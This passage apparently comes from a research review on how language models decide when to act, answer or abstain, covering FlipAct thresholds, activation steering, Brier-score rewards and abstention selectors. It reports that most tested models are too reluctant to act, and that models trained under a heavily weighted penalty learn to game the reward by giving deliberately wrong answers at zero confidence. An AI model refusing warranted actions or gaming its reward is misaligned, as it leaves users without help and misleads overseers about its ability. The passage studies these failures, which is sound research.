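To say that a model's own threshold is too high or too low, one needs a scale on which the right threshold is known. Dong and colleagues built such a scale for FlipAct, a test of whether a model can tell when an action is warranted. Each question describes an object in some state and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A rule computes the evidence from the object's distance from normal, v, and the change that the tool causes, s:

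evidence = |v| − |v + s|

If a room is two steps too dry, v is −2. A humidifier that adds two steps brings the room back to normal, so the evidence is 2 − 0 = 2 and the right answer is "yes". A dehumidifier that removes three steps gives 2 − 5 = −3, so the right answer is "no". If the room is instead three steps too wet, both answers flip, although the model needs the same knowledge about the tools. The best threshold is zero for every model.

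The researchers then fit a curve to each model's answers:

chance of "yes" = 1/(1 + e^−a(evidence − τ))

The slope a measures discrimination, and τ is the model's threshold. Of the 44 open models, 21 had a well-measured threshold with reasoning switched off, and 18 of these thresholds were above zero, meaning the model was too reluctant to act. Size does not determine the threshold, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B have the same number of parameters but thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

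The sign of τ is more reliable than its exact value. The models responded to whether an action helps or harms but hardly to how much, so their answers look more like a step than a smooth curve. τ is the point where the fitted curve would cross one half, but in 9 of the 21 models the share of "yes" answers never reached one half.

Some of the reluctance is also a preference for the word "No". To measure this preference, the researchers asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where "No" means that the model should act. A preference for "No" raises the threshold on the normal question and lowers it on the reversed one, so averaging the two thresholds cancels it out. With thresholds of 3.5 and −2.5, for example, the average of 0.5 would be real reluctance and the remaining 3 would be a preference for the word. After this correction, four of the 16 models tested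 this way had almost no reluctance left, and the other 12 were still too reluctant.

A model's threshold on FlipAct is also a poor guide to its threshold on other tasks. Thresholds on FlipAct were uncorrelated with those on When2Call, the tool-use test on which Gemma and Phi made opposite errors. A model that is reluctant to act on one task may not be reluctant on another, so a developer has to measure the threshold again for each new use.

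### Steering the threshold and training it in

Dong and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's activations that predicts the model's own "yes" and "no" answers, and added that direction while the model worked on When2Call. Mistral-Small-24B went from calling the tool on 37% of examples to calling it on 55%, and its criterion c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy changed by at most four points in any of the five models, and it was similarly stable when Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's abstentions. Discrimination stayed stable partly because Dong and colleagues only considered steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Of the 16 models they tested, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four of those also passed the controls with random and unrelated directions.

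Steering requires access to a model's activations every time it is used, so the researchers also trained four models on half of the FlipAct questions to imitate their own steered copies. The table shows results on the other half.

| | Threshold τ before | Threshold τ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 65% | 70% |
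| Gemma 3 12B | 2.17 | 0.30 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 | 0.19 | 59% | 62% |

Discrimination did not change significantly in any of the four models, although the measurements for Qwen3-8B and Mistral are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. Qwen3-8B overshot and became about as permissive as it had been reluctant. Imitating a copy steered in a random direction moved the thresholds at most a fifth as far.

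The trained models also acted more readily on six other benchmarks, in all 23 combinations the researchers could score, and AUROC barely changed where they could measure it. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had started too reluctant. Where a model had started too permissive, accuracy generally stayed about the same or fell by up to four points, though Mistral lost about ten points on a test of when to use tools. Anyone who wants to move a threshold therefore first needs to know whether it is above or below the best value. In a separate test, fifty labelled examples were enough to choose the direction and strength of steering without harm in 24 of 25 cases.

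When the answer is a single token, adding a constant to that token's logit (the bias-only correction again) is much simpler than steering and did about as well. Training has an advantage when the answer is not a single token. On two benchmarks with longer replies, models trained to imitate a steered copy moved further towards acting than models trained to imitate a copy with a raised logit for "yes".

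In the same experiments, ordinary training on the correct answers raised FlipAct accuracy by 17 to 24 points because it improved discrimination as well as the threshold. These gains did not carry over to the other benchmarks, where d′ and c rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels produced changes of similar size.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning normally gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. The model states a confidence q with each answer, and with y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one it receives

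reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, it scores 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, an average of 0.09. No other stated confidence gives a higher average. When the stated confidence equals the chance p of being right, the average score is p², so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

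The balance between the point for a right answer and the Brier penalty matters. With the penalty alone, the honest model averages −0.21, but it could score 0 by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence. If the penalty has twice the weight of the point, an honest model with probability p of being right averages p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the best policy on those questions is to give a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence.

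Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn to do this. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the Brier penalty alone had near-zero accuracy on all four datasets. With the doubled penalty, its accuracy on one reading task was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell to nearly zero. With equal weights, accuracy on the reading task stayed almost the same as after ordinary training.

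Tan and colleagues also prove a link between such rewards and the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Suppose a required confidence t is drawn at random after the model has stated q, and the answer counts only if q is above t. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). If t has density 2(1 − t), which makes low values more likely, the average reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, the same as the reward above. A model trained this way is in effect learning to abstain correctly at every threshold at once.

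Other weightings of the thresholds penalise some errors in stated confidence more than others. Under the Brier penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right loses an average of 0.04 by stating either 30% or 70% instead of 50%. Under another reward in the study, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, it loses 0.03 by stating 30% and 0.06 by stating 70%. Models trained with rewards that penalise overstatement more generally became less confident than models trained with rewards that favour it. A user who applied the same threshold to both groups of models would see different abstention rates.

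### How far the improvement reaches

With equal weights, calibration improves greatly on questions like those in training. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose supporting passages were sometimes missing. Ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, so the stated confidence was useless for choosing which answers to trust. The new reward lowered the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, but accuracy was one point lower. On six other datasets, it lowered the ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

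This kind of training has few alternatives to reinforce when a model nearly always states the same confidence, because reinforcement learning can only favour values that the model sometimes states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that stated confidence stays clustered throughout training, and proposes a supervised stage that teaches low confidence on wrong answers without teaching the wrong solutions. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

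Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) offer an explanation for the weaker results on new material. They trained ten small open models, each with a probe, to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the untrained models stated in words. Part of this gap may come from the change of format.

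The predictions followed two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option, and consistency measures how strongly the model favours one option, whether right or wrong. A model that puts 95% on a wrong option and divides the rest equally among three others has an accuracy of 2% but a consistency of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On arithmetic, where the test topics were close to the training topics, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics unlike those in training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency more closely when the models were tested on medicine or science. Across individual questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training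 data.

If this holds more widely, training will teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions where its answers vary, but not where it consistently gives the same wrong answer. No threshold on such a confidence score would remove these consistent errors without also removing many right answers. The evidence comes from small models that answered without reasoning. Damani and colleagues had their model reason about its uncertainty after answering, and leaving out that step raised the ECE on new datasets from 0.21 to 0.26, so reasoning may supply some evidence beyond how consistent the answers are.

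### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

A more direct approach is to state the required confidence in the prompt and reward the model for answering or abstaining accordingly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this, but the trained model gave about as many false answers whatever threshold the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a standard step in the training algorithm.

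The algorithm samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. Each wrong answer loses 1 point if the required confidence is 50%, and 9 points if it is 90%. After the division, a wrong answer's score is −1.73 at both levels, so the model can't learn that errors matter more at 90%. Without the division, the score is −0.75 at 50% and −6.75 at 90%.

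He et al. remove the division. Because the large penalties then make training unstable, they multiply all rewards by a factor that shrinks towards 1 − t during training, where t is the required confidence. The factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The resulting 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and on about 49% at 90%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%.

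Moon did not find this response to stated thresholds in models of similar size that lacked such training. But 81% is below the 90% that the prompt required, and the shortfall is largest where the model's knowledge is weakest. On SimpleQA Verified, a 30-billion-parameter version fell short of the required accuracy by 37 points on average, and it would have scored better by always abstaining. The researchers also compared it with a model trained by the method of Damani and colleagues, using an external rule to discard that model's answers when their confidence was below the threshold. The two had similar error rates at the same coverage. The new training therefore taught the model to move along the risk–coverage curve without an external rule, but did not clearly improve the curve.

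### Training the answerer or adding a selector

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two main options on one model, Qwen3-14B. The first used reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or abstain at a threshold given in the prompt. The researchers tried four versions of this training and ran each three times. The second left the answering model unchanged and used a separately trained copy to judge whether each answer was right. They trained this selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, then calibrated its scores on 500 more.

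The table shows averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning. At a threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstaining scores 0. The calibrated filter uses the original model's probability that its answer is true.

| | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: risk | NQ-Open: score |
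|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model, calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors in all three training runs. Most of the gain came from better discrimination, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.85. A control that used the same 8,000 labels only to rescale the original score produced no gain. The comparisons between versions of reinforcement learning were inconclusive because results varied widely from run to run.

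Reinforcement learning raised the model's threshold, cutting coverage from 79% to 28% in the best version. But the trained model barely adjusted when the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 65% to 85%, with coverage falling by only two points. Terven and colleagues point out one possible reason. If the model answers in every sampled response to a question, a higher stated threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average reward cancels the change.

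The work of He and colleagues suggests another reason. Their training reaches the reward of 1 − t and −t only at the end, and when they used it from the start, their model also failed to distinguish thresholds. They trained on 30,000 questions, whereas Terven and colleagues used 504 for reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-14B result therefore favours a selector when training is limited, but does not show which method would do better with improved rewards and more data.

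The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It still ranked answers much better than the original score did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65, but always abstaining would have earned more. At the 85% threshold, only 66% of the answers it let through were right. Some of this shortfall came from strict marking. A partial check by hand found right answers that the program had marked wrong, and correcting them brought the selector's score close to zero. The rest was mostly because the researchers had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, so its probabilities were too high for the new questions and the threshold let through too many wrong answers.
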